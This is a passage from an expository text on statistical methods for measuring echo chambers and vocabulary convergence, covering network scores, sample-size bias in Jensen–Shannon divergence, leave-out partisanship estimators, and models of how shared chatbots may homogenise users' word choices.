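Another way to measure the difference is to guess someone's community from their words. Bryden, Funk and Jansen did this in *Word usage mirrors community structure in the online social network Twitter* (2013). They found communities from the messages users sent each other, identified the words characteristic of each community, and showed that a user's words could predict their community. Karjus and Cuskley tried something similar with single tweets. A simple classifier identified the author's side 64% of the time, compared with about half the time for random guessing.

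Accuracy is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on how much text the classifier has. In the earlier example, cyclists choose "crash" and motorists choose "accident" three times out of four. If the groups are equal in size, one word identifies the writer's group correctly 75% of the time. If each word is an independent choice, going with the majority of three words raises this to 84%, and eleven words raise it to 97%. The divergence between the groups is 0.19 bits regardless of how many words the classifier has. Accuracy figures from different studies are therefore not comparable unless the classifiers had similar amounts of text.

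### Scoring the network itself

Many measures of echo chambers ignore words and look only at who interacts with whom. Modularity, which the Louvain algorithm tries to maximise, compares the share of links that fall inside communities with the share one would expect if links formed at random:

Q = Σ [L/m − (k/2m)²]

Here m is the number of links in the network, L is the number of links inside a community, k is the number of link ends attached to that community's members, and the sum runs over all communities. If two communities have equal numbers of link ends and 90% of all links connect members of the same community, Q is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

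Modularity does not show whether the communities disagree. *Quantifying the Echo Chamber Effect* (Alatawi, Sheth and Liu, 2023) points out that a network can have high modularity without being polarised. Fans of two bands might rarely talk to each other simply because they like different music.

Random-walk controversy, which Garimella and colleagues proposed in 2016, asks how easily someone who wanders from link to link would cross from one side to the other. The researcher splits the network into two sides, starts walks on both, and stops each walk when it reaches one of the best-connected users on either side. The score is:

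RWC = P(A from A) × P(B from B) − P(A from B) × P(B from A)

P(A from B) is the probability that a walk ending on side A began on side B. If 90% of the walks that end on each side also began there, the score is 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.80. If the starting side makes no difference, the score is zero. The drawback is that the method always needs two sides, even when a network has six communities or no real division.

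In 2021, Cinelli and colleagues instead assigned each user a political leaning, based for example on the content the user shared, and correlated it with the average leaning of the user's neighbours in the network. A strong correlation means that people mostly interact with others who think as they do. This comes closest to the everyday idea of an echo chamber, but estimating every user's leaning takes a lot of work and introduces errors. The measure also fails if everyone holds the same view, because there is no variation to correlate, even though every user then meets only like-minded people.

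Opinions and contacts can also change separately. In *Inside the Echo Chamber*, Balsamo, Gelardi and colleagues (2019) followed 43 weeks of Twitter debate about the impeachment of Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff. They measured coherence, an average over all interactions in which a mention between people with the same opinion counts as 1 and a mention between people at opposite extremes counts as 0.14. Coherence fell, which they attributed to more contact between the two camps, yet opinions stayed split. A researcher who measured only contacts would have reported a weakening echo chamber, even though the measured opinions showed no change. The increase in contact may not mean greater openness either, since people can mention opponents to attack them.

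All of these measures need a record of ties between people, which users of a chatbot generally do not have with one another.

### Scores that combine links and language

The Echo Chamber Score, which Alatawi and colleagues introduced, uses both links and text. A neural network gives each user a position in an abstract space, based on the content of their tweets and on whom they retweet. For each user, the researcher then calculates the average distance to members of the user's own community (a) and to members of the nearest other community (b). The user's score is:

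½ × [1 + (b − a) / max(a, b)]

If the nearest other community is twice as far away as the user's own, the score is 0.75. If the two are equally far away, the score is 0.5, which means no separation. A community's score is the average over its members, and a topic's score is the average over its communities.

Alatawi and colleagues tried this on retweet networks for two divisive topics and two uncontroversial ones, the Super Bowl and SXSW (a music, film and technology festival in Texas).

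| Topic | Echo Chamber Score | Same, without the text of tweets | Random-walk controversy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 0.714 | 0.571 | 0.419 |
| Abortion | 0.626 | 0.550 | 0.512 |
| Super Bowl | 0.485 | 0.438 | 0.273 |
| SXSW | 0.465 | 0.464 | 0.483 |

The Echo Chamber Score separates the divisive topics from the harmless ones, more clearly when it includes the text. Random-walk controversy gives the festival a higher score than guns. The researchers argue that having to split every network into two sides hinders this method in general, which may matter here because the festival's network had six communities.

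The test covered only four topics, and the score has weaknesses. It counts each community equally, whatever its size. The Super Bowl network had communities of 5,398, 39 and 23 users, so 62 people determined two thirds of that topic's score. The score is also partly circular. The neural network learns to place users so that their positions reproduce the retweet links, and the communities come from those same links, so communities would tend to look compact even if their members wrote nothing distinctive.

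More importantly for homogenisation, the score depends only on the ratio of the two distances, a and b. If all users came to write more alike and every distance halved, the score would not change.

Measuring sameness within groups separately from difference between groups avoids this problem. *Transformer-Based Quantification of the Echo Chamber Effect in Online Communities* (Ghafouri, Alatawi and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to turn up to 200 of each user's recent tweets into lists of 768 numbers representing their meaning, then averaged them into one list per user. It measured sameness within a group by how little its members' lists varied. If every distance between members halved, this variance would fall to a quarter, so the measure would register the change. It measured the difference between two groups by how accurately a classifier could tell their members apart.

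The classifier was right 92% of the time for the two sides of the gun debate, 89% for abortion and 86% for the war in Ukraine. It was also right 82% of the time for two groups of people who had tweeted about SXSW, although members of those groups varied two to four times as much as members of the gun groups. High accuracy alone therefore doesn't show political division. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot identify what separates the groups, which could be politics, age, dialect or location. A researcher using lists of word frequencies can at least look up which words differ.

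Echo chambers are hard to measure partly because, as Safarpoor Dehkordi, Bonchi and colleagues (2026) note in *JECHO*, they have no universally accepted mathematical definition. The paper proposes one with three conditions: the members' opinions vary little, their average opinion is far from the whole population's average, and they have few links to outsiders compared with the links among themselves. The researcher has to choose a threshold for each condition. The second condition also excludes a population that has converged as a whole, because no group within it can be far from the average.

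## Correcting for sample size and topic

If a researcher randomly splits one cycling forum's posts into two piles and compares their word frequencies, the Jensen–Shannon divergence will almost always be above zero, because some words land more often in one pile by chance. This error is larger when there is less text, so the divergence can change when people write more or less, even if their language stays the same. Differences in topic need a separate correction.

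### Why samples from the same source differ

Suppose cyclists use "crash" and "accident" equally often, and a researcher draws one word for each of two samples. The divergence is 0 when the words match and 1 bit when they differ, and each happens half the time. The average is therefore 0.5 bits, although the true divergence is 0.

With larger samples, the error comes from the entropies. A sample contains too much of some words and misses others, so it usually looks less varied than its source. If the source has V distinct words and the sample is n words long, the sample's entropy is too low by about (V − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits on average. Two such samples pooled are 2n words long, so their entropy is too low by only half as much. The divergence is the pooled entropy minus the average entropy of the two samples, which makes it too high by about:

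(V − 1) / (4n ln 2)

With a vocabulary of 5,000 words, the error is about 0.09 bits for samples of 20,000 words and 0.009 bits for samples of 200,000.

This approximation is less accurate when many words are rare, as they are in every natural language. In *Studying Lexical Dynamics and Language Change via Generalized Entropies*, Koplenig, Wolfer and Müller-Spitzer (2019) counted 237 million words from seven decades of the German news magazine *Der Spiegel*, and 62% of the 4 million distinct words occurred only once. Longer texts contain more distinct words, so V grows with n and the error shrinks more slowly than the formula implies. In one of the cases that Gerlach and colleagues worked out, ten times as much text cuts the error by only about half.

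Gerlach and colleagues also drew pairs of samples from the word frequencies in Google's collection of digitised books. With about 100,000 words in each sample, the average divergence was about 0.1 bits, even though both samples came from the same source. More sophisticated entropy estimators reduced this error, but it still shrank slowly as the samples grew.

They suggest a version of the divergence that squares each word's share instead of using logarithms. Its error shrinks faster as the sample grows, but it depends almost entirely on the most common words. In *Der Spiegel*, just 27 words, such as "die" (the) and "er" (he), made up 92% of the sum of squares. A word like "delve" would barely affect the result, so this version is a poor choice for studying how chatbots change vocabulary.

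### When the amount of text changes

Suppose two forums differ by a true divergence of 0.05 bits, share a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and produce 20,000 words each per month. Their members then start drafting posts with a chatbot, and output rises to 200,000 words each. By the formula, the measured divergence falls from about 0.14 to 0.06 bits. A researcher could easily report that the chatbot had made the two groups' language more similar, although the drop came only from the larger samples.

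The reverse can happen if people leave the forums to ask a chatbot instead. As output falls back to 20,000 words, the groups appear to drift apart. The pooled text also appears to lose about 5% of its effective number of words, because smaller samples have lower entropy. The researcher would then see false signs of both an echo chamber and homogenisation.

Koplenig and colleagues found this problem in real data. They measured the divergence between each month of *Der Spiegel* and the month before, and it declined over the decades, as if the language were changing more slowly. They then shuffled all the articles and cut them into artificial months of the original lengths. Shuffling removed any real change over time, but the divergence still declined in much the same way. The apparent slowdown was largely due to the growing amount of text.

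They tried several remedies and checked each one by correlating the divergence with the amount of text in each month. A successful remedy should bring this correlation close to zero in the shuffled data.

| Text used | Correlation in real months | Correlation in shuffled months |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −0.76 | −0.91 |
| 75,819 words drawn at random from each month | −0.16 | −0.69 |
| The first 75,819 words of each month | 0.12 | 0.08 |

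Drawing the same number of words at random from each month, a common remedy, didn't work, probably because words tend to repeat within an article. An article about a strike uses "strike" many times. A random draw from a long month spreads over more articles than one from a short month, so single articles distort it less. Taking the first 75,819 words of each month mostly solved the problem, but it discarded over 85% of the longest month.

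Clumping also makes post length matter, even when the total number of words is fixed. A sample of 20,000 words might contain 2,000 short posts or 20 long ones, and the long ones will reflect the preoccupations of a few people. If a chatbot makes posts longer, samples with a fixed word count will contain fewer of them, and groups may appear to diverge. Fixing both the number of writers and the number of words from each therefore seems safest.

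### Guessing a speaker's party from one phrase

Another approach is to choose a measure less sensitive to the amount of text. *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2019) does this for speeches in the US Congress from 1873 to 2016. In its data, 7,732 speakers used 508,352 distinct two-word phrases a total of 287 million times.

They imagine a listener who knows how often each party uses each phrase but has no other information about the speaker. After hearing one phrase, the listener works out the probability that the speaker is a Republican:

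ρ = (Republican frequency) / (Republican frequency + Democratic frequency)

The partisanship of speech is the average probability that a listener assigns to the speaker's true party. It is 0.5 if the parties talk identically and 1 if they have no phrases in common. If cyclists choose "crash" three times out of four and motorists choose "accident" three times out of four, the equivalent value is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. A listener who always guesses the more likely group would be right 75% of the time, but this value is lower because it also counts how uncertain the listener is about each guess.

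The naive estimate of partisanship, which uses observed phrase frequencies, overstates it by counting chance differences in word use as partisan ones. If only one person ever used a phrase, and that person was a Republican, the method treats the phrase as perfect evidence of being a Republican. Because the method is then tested on the same speech, this inference appears correct. With half a million phrases, many of them rare, these errors accumulate into a large bias.

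The leave-out estimator avoids this by never scoring speakers with probabilities learned from their own words:

1. Set aside everything that one speaker said.
2. Calculate ρ for each phrase from everybody else's speech.
3. Go through the phrases of the speaker who was set aside, and average the probability that each one gives to the speaker's true party.
4. Repeat this for every speaker, average the results within each party, and then average the two parties.

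The method excludes phrases that only one person used. An example shows why it works. Two groups write equal amounts, and exactly two people use a rare word, once each. If group membership has no effect on language, those two people are equally likely to be in the same group or in different groups.

| Who uses the word | Naive score | Leave-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Two people in the same group | 1 | 1 |
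| One person in each group | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The naive method shows a large difference between the groups where none exists. The leave-out method gives a score of 0 when the only other user is in the opposite group, which exactly offsets the matches that occur by chance.

According to the naive estimates, speech in Congress was much more partisan in the past, and the recent rise is small by comparison. The leave-out estimates instead show that partisanship was low and fairly steady until the early 1990s and then rose steeply.

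Gentzkow and colleagues checked both methods by assigning party labels to speakers at random, which makes the true value 0.5 in every year. The naive estimates stayed far above 0.5 and rose and fell much as they did with the real labels, so most of their variation over time was an artefact of how much speech each Congress produced. The leave-out estimates stayed close to 0.5. Jensen and colleagues' earlier index of polarisation in Congress, published in 2012, also failed this check. This casts doubt on their conclusion that polarisation had been as high in the past as it was when they wrote.

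The leave-out estimator cannot separate party from other influences on speech, such as region. Gentzkow and colleagues therefore prefer a statistical model that accounts for each speaker's state, gender and chamber, and shrinks a phrase's estimated party difference towards zero unless the evidence for it is strong. In simulations, the leave-out estimates were slightly too high and the model's estimates were too low, but both show the same steep rise. According to the model, a listener who heard a one-minute speech would on average assign the speaker's true party a probability of 0.54 in 1873–1875, 0.57 in 1989–1990 and 0.73 in 2007–2009.

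Hofmarcher, Adhikari and Grün (2022), in *Gaining Insights on U.S. Senate Speeches*, found a similar recent pattern using a model that places senators on a scale by their word choices, without data on their parties. The gap between the parties was negligible before the 1990s, then grew quickly and peaked around 2010. This supports the finding of a steep rise, but the speeches come from the same database and begin in 1981, so we can't use them to confirm that partisanship was low in the nineteenth century.

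### Choice of topic and choice of words

Even a perfect correction for sample size does not remove differences caused by topic. Suppose two forums discuss repairs and racing in exactly the same words, but one devotes 75% of its text to repairs and the other 25%. If the two subjects had no words in common, the divergence would be 0.19 bits, the same as between the cyclists who prefer "crash" and the motorists who prefer "accident", even though there is no lexical segregation between the forums.

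Demszky, Garg and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Polarization in Social Media*, separated the two kinds of difference in 4.4 million tweets about 21 mass shootings in the United States. They classed users as Democrats or Republicans according to which party they followed more politicians from, and applied the leave-out estimator to single words and two-word phrases. Partisanship ranged from 0.517 to 0.547 across the shootings, excluding one for which they had only a day of tweets. When they assigned parties at random, it was close to 0.5.

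These values look small because they measure how much a listener learns from a single word or phrase. Demszky and colleagues report about 0.53 for recent Congresses on the same measure, and Gentzkow's results show how much a listener can learn from a minute of such speech.

To find topics, Demszky and colleagues used word embeddings to group tweets with similar content into eight clusters, such as news, solidarity, and laws and policy. They dropped the roughly 22% of tweets that were hardest to place. They then made two calculations:

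- For choice of topic, they replaced each tweet with the name of its topic and ran the leave-out estimator on the names. The listener learns that a tweet is about policy, for example, but not what it says.
- For choice of words, they ran the estimator separately on the tweets in each topic, and averaged the results according to each topic's share of the tweets.

For most of the shootings, partisanship was higher within topics than between them. It also rose within topics from 2015 to 2018, while partisanship in the choice of topic stayed about the same. The most partisan topics were the shooter's identity and ideology (0.55 on average) and laws and policy (0.54). News was the least partisan, at 0.51. Gentzkow and colleagues found much the same in Congress, using 22 topics they defined by hand. The rise in partisanship there came mainly from how the parties discussed a subject, such as whether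 they said "death tax" or "estate tax", and less from which subjects they raised.

By contrast, Karjus and Cuskley found that left- and right-leaning Twitter users differed especially in their topics. The findings may disagree because Karjus and Cuskley collected tweets on any subject, whereas Demszky and colleagues included only tweets about particular shootings, which left less room for topics to vary.

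The split also depends on how finely the researcher divides the topics. If Democrats tweet about background checks and Republicans about armed guards, both could fall under laws and policy, and the difference would count as a choice of words. With 50 topics instead of eight, it might count as a choice of topic. A difference within a topic therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people are saying the same thing in different words.

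Dividing text into topics also makes each sample smaller. If two groups write 200,000 words each, spread evenly over eight topics, each topic has 25,000 words per group. If every topic still uses the full vocabulary of 5,000 words, the error in a naive divergence rises from 0.009 to 0.07 bits. Separating topics to remove one false difference can therefore easily introduce another, unless the method also corrects for sample size.

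### Finding the words behind a difference

A single score doesn't show which words cause a difference, and ranking words by how many times more often one group uses them puts rare words at the top. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) proposed a widely used solution, which is to compare the odds of a word in the two groups, with a prior added, and divide the result by its uncertainty.

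The prior is a set of imaginary occurrences, usually in proportion to how common each word is in general. It pulls the estimates for rare words towards no difference. If a group uses a word y times in n words of text, and the prior adds a occurrences of that word and a₀ words in total, the group's log-odds are:

ln[(y + a) / (n + a₀ − y − a)]

The difference between the two groups' log-odds is the log-odds ratio, δ. Its variance is roughly 1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a), where y₁ and y₂ are the two groups' counts. Dividing δ by the square root of the variance gives a z-score, which is large only if the difference is large compared with what chance could produce.

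Suppose cyclists and motorists write 20,000 words each. Cyclists use "prang", British slang for a minor collision, three times, and motorists never use it. The prior adds 2,000 words to each group in proportion to their frequency in the pooled text, including 0.15 uses of "prang" and 10 of "crash".

| Word | Uses by cyclists | Uses by motorists | Odds ratio with the prior | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
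| prang | 3 | 0 | 21 | 1.2 |
| crash | 150 | 50 | 2.7 | 6.5 |

Without the prior, the odds ratio for "prang" would be infinite. With it, "prang" still has the larger ratio, but its z-score is well within the range of chance, while the score for "crash" is far outside it.

A z-score beyond about 2 in either direction would be unusual for one word, but a vocabulary of 5,000 words could produce around 250 such scores by chance. The scores also grow with the amount of text, so a word can appear to become more distinctive just because people write more. Demszky and colleagues therefore compared events with the plain log-odds ratio, though they used z-scores to find the most partisan words within an event.

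Their comparison shows how one word can reveal framing. Democrats were always more likely than Republicans to use "terrorist" when the shooter was white, and always less likely when the shooter was not. Total counts over all the shootings could have hidden this pattern, because the two differences would partly cancel out. But shooters at schools and places of worship were overwhelmingly white, so the setting may explain some of the difference.

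### Shuffled labels and the preparation of text

A shuffled-label test, like the check on the history of Congress, works with almost any measure. The researcher randomly reassigns people to groups of the original sizes, recalculates the measure, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If ten of 1,000 shuffles produce a divergence at least as large as the real one, a divergence that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time.

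The researcher should shuffle people between the groups, not words. If one cyclist writes "prang" 40 times, shuffling words would scatter those uses across both groups, and the shuffled data would almost never be as unbalanced as the real data. The researcher would then mistake one person's habit for a difference between groups. Shuffling people avoids this because all 40 uses stay in the same group.

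A significant result doesn't show why the groups differ, so a researcher interested in lexical segregation should run the test within topics.

Removing common words before measuring divergence can also change the result. In *Der Spiegel*, the 100 most common words make up over 40% of the text. If two groups use these words identically, all of the difference between them is in the remaining 60% or so, and removing the common words raises the divergence by about two thirds. The error from sample size rises by about the same proportion, because the text is much shorter but has almost as many distinct words. *Language bubbles in online social networks* removed 1,000 common words, so its divergences aren't directly comparable with those from studies that removed a different number.

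Removing rare words reduces the error, but often not by enough. Gentzkow and colleagues excluded 99% of phrases and found that their naive estimates were still substantially wrong, by amounts that varied over time. Removing rare words would also discard many of the words that make a small community distinctive.

Keeping the text length constant makes the error similar across periods but does not eliminate it. The error can also change if the vocabulary does. By the earlier formula, if a chatbot led people to stop using 1,000 of their 5,000 words, the error in samples of 20,000 words would fall from 0.090 to 0.072 bits. The groups would seem to converge slightly even if the true divergence between them had not changed. A researcher can check for this by repeating the shuffled-label test in each period to see whether the average shuffled divergence falls too.

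## Applying the measures to people who share one model

Members of a cycling forum read one another's posts. If they left the forum and put their questions to the same chatbot instead, they might still come to write alike, but because of the chatbot rather than one another. Several of the measures described so far could not be used, because there would be no posts between members to analyze.

### Why a chatbot's users are not a community

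The users of a chatbot have no ties to one another. Impiccichè and Viviani (2025), in *Comparing Echo Chamber Detection Metrics*, treat social interaction as essential to an echo chamber, whereas a person can be in a filter bubble alone. *Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers* (2026) includes this requirement in its mathematics by excluding groups of one from its count of echo chambers. By these definitions, ten million people who each talk only to a chatbot are not in an echo chamber, however alike they become. If the chatbot treats them all the same, they are not in filter bubbles either, because a filter bubble depends on a profile of the individual user.

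Some researchers use the term "echo chamber" more loosely. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) compared a chat interface with two other ways of searching a catalogue of live events. People who used the chat saw a narrower slice of the catalogue and more often asked for events it did not contain. The study calls this an echo chamber because people asked for what they expected to find, and the results reflected those expectations. A measure based on ties between users would not detect this kind of narrowing.

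Most people also presumably choose a chatbot because it is free, convenient or already on their phone, not because its other users agree with them. Researchers therefore avoid a problem they face with forums, whose members may have talked alike before they joined. The users of a very popular chatbot had little in common beforehand. The difficulty remains when a study compares users with non-users, who may already differ in age, occupation and education.

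Conversations with a chatbot are mostly private, so a user cannot tell that thousands of other people have received the same phrase. Forum members can see which words the others use, adopt them to show that they belong, and make fun of a phrase that has become a cliché. Without that visibility, convergence among chatbot users could go further before anyone reacts to it. Privacy also hinders researchers, who can estimate how often a forum member has read a word but usually not how often a chatbot has suggested it to a user.

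Finally, a chatbot has no standing in a group to protect, and its developer can change its habits for everyone at once. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier models often inserted "delve" into text they edited, while later ones tend to remove it. In a community, a new word spreads as members copy each other, so it can take a long time to reach distant members. This fits with *Language bubbles in online social networks*, which finds that communities further apart in the network differ more in vocabulary. All users of a chatbot are one step away from it, so researchers can't test whether their vocabulary varies with their distance from it. They can instead look for a change in users' vocabulary shortly after an update.

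People who use the same chatbot may share less than they appear to, because its answers can depend on the user. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites experiments in which chatbots' answers changed with the user's nationality or political affiliation. People who use different chatbots may also share more than they appear to. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites studies in which people's writing converged even when they used models from different companies.

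### One hub and many listeners

Yakura and colleagues call this arrangement a hub-and-spoke structure, in which many people talk to a few systems. They consider it closer to early broadcasting than to the peer-to-peer networks of the internet. To illustrate a hub's effect, they simulated 2,000 speakers who each prefer one of two synonyms. Each speaker has about six contacts, mostly close neighbours with a few distant ones, and about 10% of speakers start out preferring the rarer synonym.

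At each step, a randomly chosen speaker usually copies the current preference of a random contact. With a probability of 0.5%, the speaker instead makes a fresh choice, with a 10% chance of picking the rarer synonym. These fresh choices keep pulling the population back towards its original usage. After 100 generations of 2,000 steps each, the researchers added a hub that always uses the rarer synonym and linked between 0.5% and 10% of the speakers directly to it. For comparison, they ran the same simulation with the hub replaced by one speaker who also always used the rarer synonym but had only the usual six contacts.

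The hub spread the rarer synonym much further than the stubborn speaker did, including to people with no direct link to the hub. The number of people who copy each of them directly suggests why. A hub that reaches 10% of speakers has 200 listeners, each with about seven contacts, including the hub. About 29 people therefore copy the hub in each generation, while about 10 choose afresh. Only about one person per generation copies the stubborn speaker. A hub that reaches just 0.5% of speakers has ten listeners, and only about 1.4 people copy it per generation, so it loses most of its direct advantage over the stubborn speaker.

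The simulation therefore shows what happens if a source has many listeners who copy it as readily as they copy their friends, not that people treat chatbots this way. The simulated speakers also never avoid a word because of where it came from, whereas the podcasters Yakura and colleagues studied eventually seem to have avoided "delve" for that reason. The most useful lesson is probably that a hub's word can reach non-users through their friends, which is one reason comparing users with non-users could understate the effect.

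### Broadcasting, dictionaries and schools

If chatbots resemble broadcasting, one could argue that they are nothing new. Dictionaries fixed spellings, schools taught a standard grammar, and national radio brought the same few accents into millions of homes. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) cites a related view that large language models are cultural and social technologies, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies.

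This reply is partly right. Language was changing long before 2022, so a study needs to compare any fall in diversity with the earlier trend. Regional accents also survived decades of national radio, which suggests that people can hear one variety of a language every day and keep speaking another.

Unlike a radio announcer, a chatbot can write people's letters for them, and the recipients may not know which words came from it. Chatbots could therefore change much of what people read even if they never changed how anyone speaks. Yakura and colleagues add that a chatbot composes a new reply for each user from the same underlying patterns, in something like a conversation, whereas print repeats a fixed text. Such repeated, varied exposure might affect people's own language more than radio does, but this has not been tested.

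The older institutions were also mostly national. American schools taught "color" and British schools taught "colour", so each country could standardise its spelling without becoming more like the other. A chatbot with the same habits in both countries could reduce differences between them as well as within them. The history of broadcasting therefore gives some reason to doubt that spoken language will change much, but it is a weaker guide to writing.

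### Chatbots that learn from their users

The hub in the simulation influences people but never learns from them. Thejaswi and colleagues allow influence in both directions. Their model, whose long-run results appeared earlier, proceeds in rounds. In each round, an author's style moves part of the way towards a target:

new style = (1 − α) × current style + α × target

target = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × chatbot's style

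The conformity parameter λ determines where the author ends up, and the adaptation rate α determines how quickly. Suppose that a cyclist prefers to use "collision" 40% of the time, the chatbot uses it 70% of the time, and λ is 0.5. The target is then 55%. With α = 0.2, the cyclist reaches 43% after one round and 53% after ten. With α = 0.02 and the same target, the cyclist reaches only 43% after ten rounds. A small effect in a short study could therefore mean that people barely conform, or that they conform slowly.

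Thejaswi and colleagues compare three kinds of chatbot:

- A fixed chatbot is the same for everyone and never changes.
- A retrained chatbot is also the same for everyone, but in each round it moves towards the average style of its users.
- A personalised chatbot starts out the same for everyone, and each user's copy then adapts. As before, ρ is the share of its feedback that comes from its own user.

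The three quantities are all based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. D is the average divergence between pairs of authors, M is the average divergence between an author and the chatbot that author uses, and Q is the average divergence between pairs of personalised chatbots. Q is always zero when the authors share one chatbot.

### The four synonyms again

In the earlier example, cyclists and motorists chose among four words for the same event, and the chatbot used "collision" 70% of the time. If we treat each group as one author with λ = 0.5, the formulas of Thejaswi and colleagues give the following long-run results.

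| | Total diversity | Within-community diversity | D (bits) | M (bits) | Q (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.00 | 3.30 | 0.278 | 0.211 | 0 |
| Fixed chatbot | 3.56 | 3.36 | 0.080 | 0.054 | 0 |
| Retrained chatbot | 4.00 | 3.82 | 0.066 | 0.017 | 0 |
| Personalised, ρ = 2/3 | 4.00 | 3.60 | 0.151 | 0.005 | 0.066 |
| Fully personalised, ρ = 1 | 4.00 | 3.30 | 0.278 | 0 | 0.278 |

The fixed chatbot gives the same result as in the earlier example. The retrained chatbot gradually stops favouring "collision", because it keeps learning from people who favour that word less. It ends up using all four words equally often, which matches the average of the two groups' preferences. Cyclists then use their own two favourite words 65% of the time, down from 80%, and the motorists' favourites 35% of the time. The chatbot has in effect passed each group's words to the other, so the pooled text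 has lost no variety.

A study of the population's vocabulary that reported only D would rank these two chatbots in the wrong order. The retrained chatbot leaves less divergence between the groups than the fixed one, but more total diversity. With either chatbot, the groups' shares differ by 0.15 for every word. The divergence is higher with the fixed chatbot because three of the words have become less common, and a gap of 0.15 adds more to the divergence when a word is rare. Thejaswi and colleagues prove that whenever all authors have the same λ, fixed and retrained chatbots leave identical differences between them. Any gap in D then comes from how the Jensen–Shannon divergence treats rare and common features.

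M is also easy to misread. It falls to zero for the fully personalised chatbot even though neither group has changed, because each copy of the chatbot has adapted to its user. A study therefore needs to establish whether the people or the chatbot changed before treating a close match between them as evidence of homogenisation.

In the example, the groups lose half of their differences with either shared chatbot, but the divergence falls by about three quarters because it is roughly proportional to the square of the differences when they are small. A researcher can estimate the proportion of the differences that remains by dividing the final divergence by the initial one and taking the square root. This gives 0.54 for the fixed chatbot and 0.49 for the retrained one, close to the true value of 0.5.

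### When some people conform more than others

The retrained chatbot preserved total diversity only because the two groups conformed equally and contributed equally to its training. If λ is instead 0.25 for cyclists and 0.75 for motorists, the cyclists conform less and so put more of their own style into the text the chatbot learns from. Its style settles at three parts cyclist to one part motorist. Motorists end up using the cyclists' favourite words 54% of the time, more often than they use their own, and total diversity falls to 3.82. Later versions of a chatbot could similarly contain less minority usage if people who feel insecure about their language defer to it most.

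Unequal conformity can also create new differences. Suppose two motorists have identical vocabularies, but one uses the fixed chatbot with λ = 0.5 and the other ignores it. The divergence between them rises from zero to 0.095 bits, which is more than the 0.080 bits that remain between cyclists and motorists who all use it. A chatbot could thus narrow existing divisions in a population while creating a new one between heavy and light users.

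This probably explains part of the pattern in the simulations by Thejaswi and colleagues, in which λ varied from author to author. Measured only by how far apart the authors were, the final diversity was 0.067 with a retrained chatbot, 0.083 with a fixed one and 0.107 with personalised ones (ρ = 2/3). The fixed chatbot had a random style of its own, which could draw the most conformist authors away from the rest, whereas a retrained chatbot draws them towards the middle.

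Diversity in the simulations also dipped below its final level after about five rounds and then partly recovered. With personalised chatbots, this happened because every copy started from the same style and took time to adapt to its user. A round does not correspond to any particular length of time, so we can't say whether real users are at such a low point now. But a fall measured soon after people adopt a chatbot might overstate the lasting effect.

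Nobody has estimated λ for a real population, and it probably varies between tasks. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), people practised supporting an AI partner that described a personal problem, and some received coaching from an AI. The study scored how much conversations differed in meaning from one participant to another. When language models played the supporter, the scores were 0.18 to 0.20, compared with about 0.44 for a random selection of human conversations. The scores of people who received AI coaching did not move towards the models' scores. This suggests that people can learn from a chatbot without copying it, although it is not a direct estimate of λ, which concerns style.

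### What the model leaves out

The results depend heavily on the assumption that each author's preferred style never changes, which means that authors with λ below 1 always keep some of their differences. If authors instead came to prefer the style they had settled into, and then moved halfway towards the fixed chatbot again, total diversity in the example would fall from 3.56 to 3.10. After enough repetitions, everyone would write exactly like the chatbot, and the total would be 2.56. In an experiment by Yakura and colleagues, participants kept using a chatbot's words a few minutes after the conversation ended. This is weak evidence that preferences can shift, and it doesn't show how long a shift would last.

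The figure of 4.00 for the retrained chatbot is probably too optimistic, because retraining in the model also copies the users' average style perfectly, including its rarest words. Real training uses only a sample. If a word makes up one in every 10,000 words, a sample of 10,000 words has a 37% chance of missing it. A chatbot trained without the word is unlikely to suggest it, so authors with λ = 0.5 would come to use it half as often, and the next sample would miss it 61% of the time. Real training sets are vastly larger, but many words are also vastly rarer than this one. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite research in which models trained indiscriminately on other models' output lost the rare parts of the original distribution. They also cite a finding that developers can avoid this by adding model output to human writing instead of replacing the human writing with it.

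Authors in the model influence one another only through the chatbot. Liapis and Panagopoulos argue that machine-written phrasing can also spread when people reuse it or institutions adopt it, without anyone retraining the chatbot. This could increase convergence and extend it to people who never use a chatbot. The simulation by Yakura and colleagues includes this kind of spread but not retraining, so neither model covers both.

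Finally, the model describes only style. Two authors could converge completely in it and still disagree about everything they write.

### The price of monoculture

In the game described earlier, authors choose their own λ and tend to conform more than is best for the group. Thejaswi and colleagues use the term "price of monoculture" for the diversity that would remain if everyone made the best choice for the group, divided by the diversity that remains when people choose for themselves. They measure diversity here by the squared distances between authors. As before, b is the benefit of being easy to read, c is the cost of departing from one's own style, and θ is the value of being distinct from others. If all authors are alike in these respects and b is greater than 2θ, the price is:

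[(b + c − θ) / (b + c − 2θ)]²

In the earlier example with b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1, authors kept a third of their differences when keeping half would have been best, so the price is (1/2)² ÷ (1/3)² = 2.25. If θ is zero, the price is 1, because authors lose nothing they value by becoming more alike.

When b lies between θ and 2θ, the group does best if nobody conforms, but each author still gains by conforming. With b = 2, c = 1 and θ = 1, authors give up half of their differences and the price is 4. Every author would be better off if nobody conformed, but any author who alone refused to conform would be worse off than if they had conformed too.

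The name "price of monoculture" is somewhat misleading, because it measures lost variety, not lost welfare, and can be very high when the harm is small. If c falls from 1 to 0.1 in the last example, authors keep only an eleventh of their differences and the price rises from 4 to 121, but the welfare loss per author falls by two thirds. In this example, easier reading exactly makes up for the lost distinctiveness, so the only net loss comes from authors giving up their own style, which those with a low c hardly mind.

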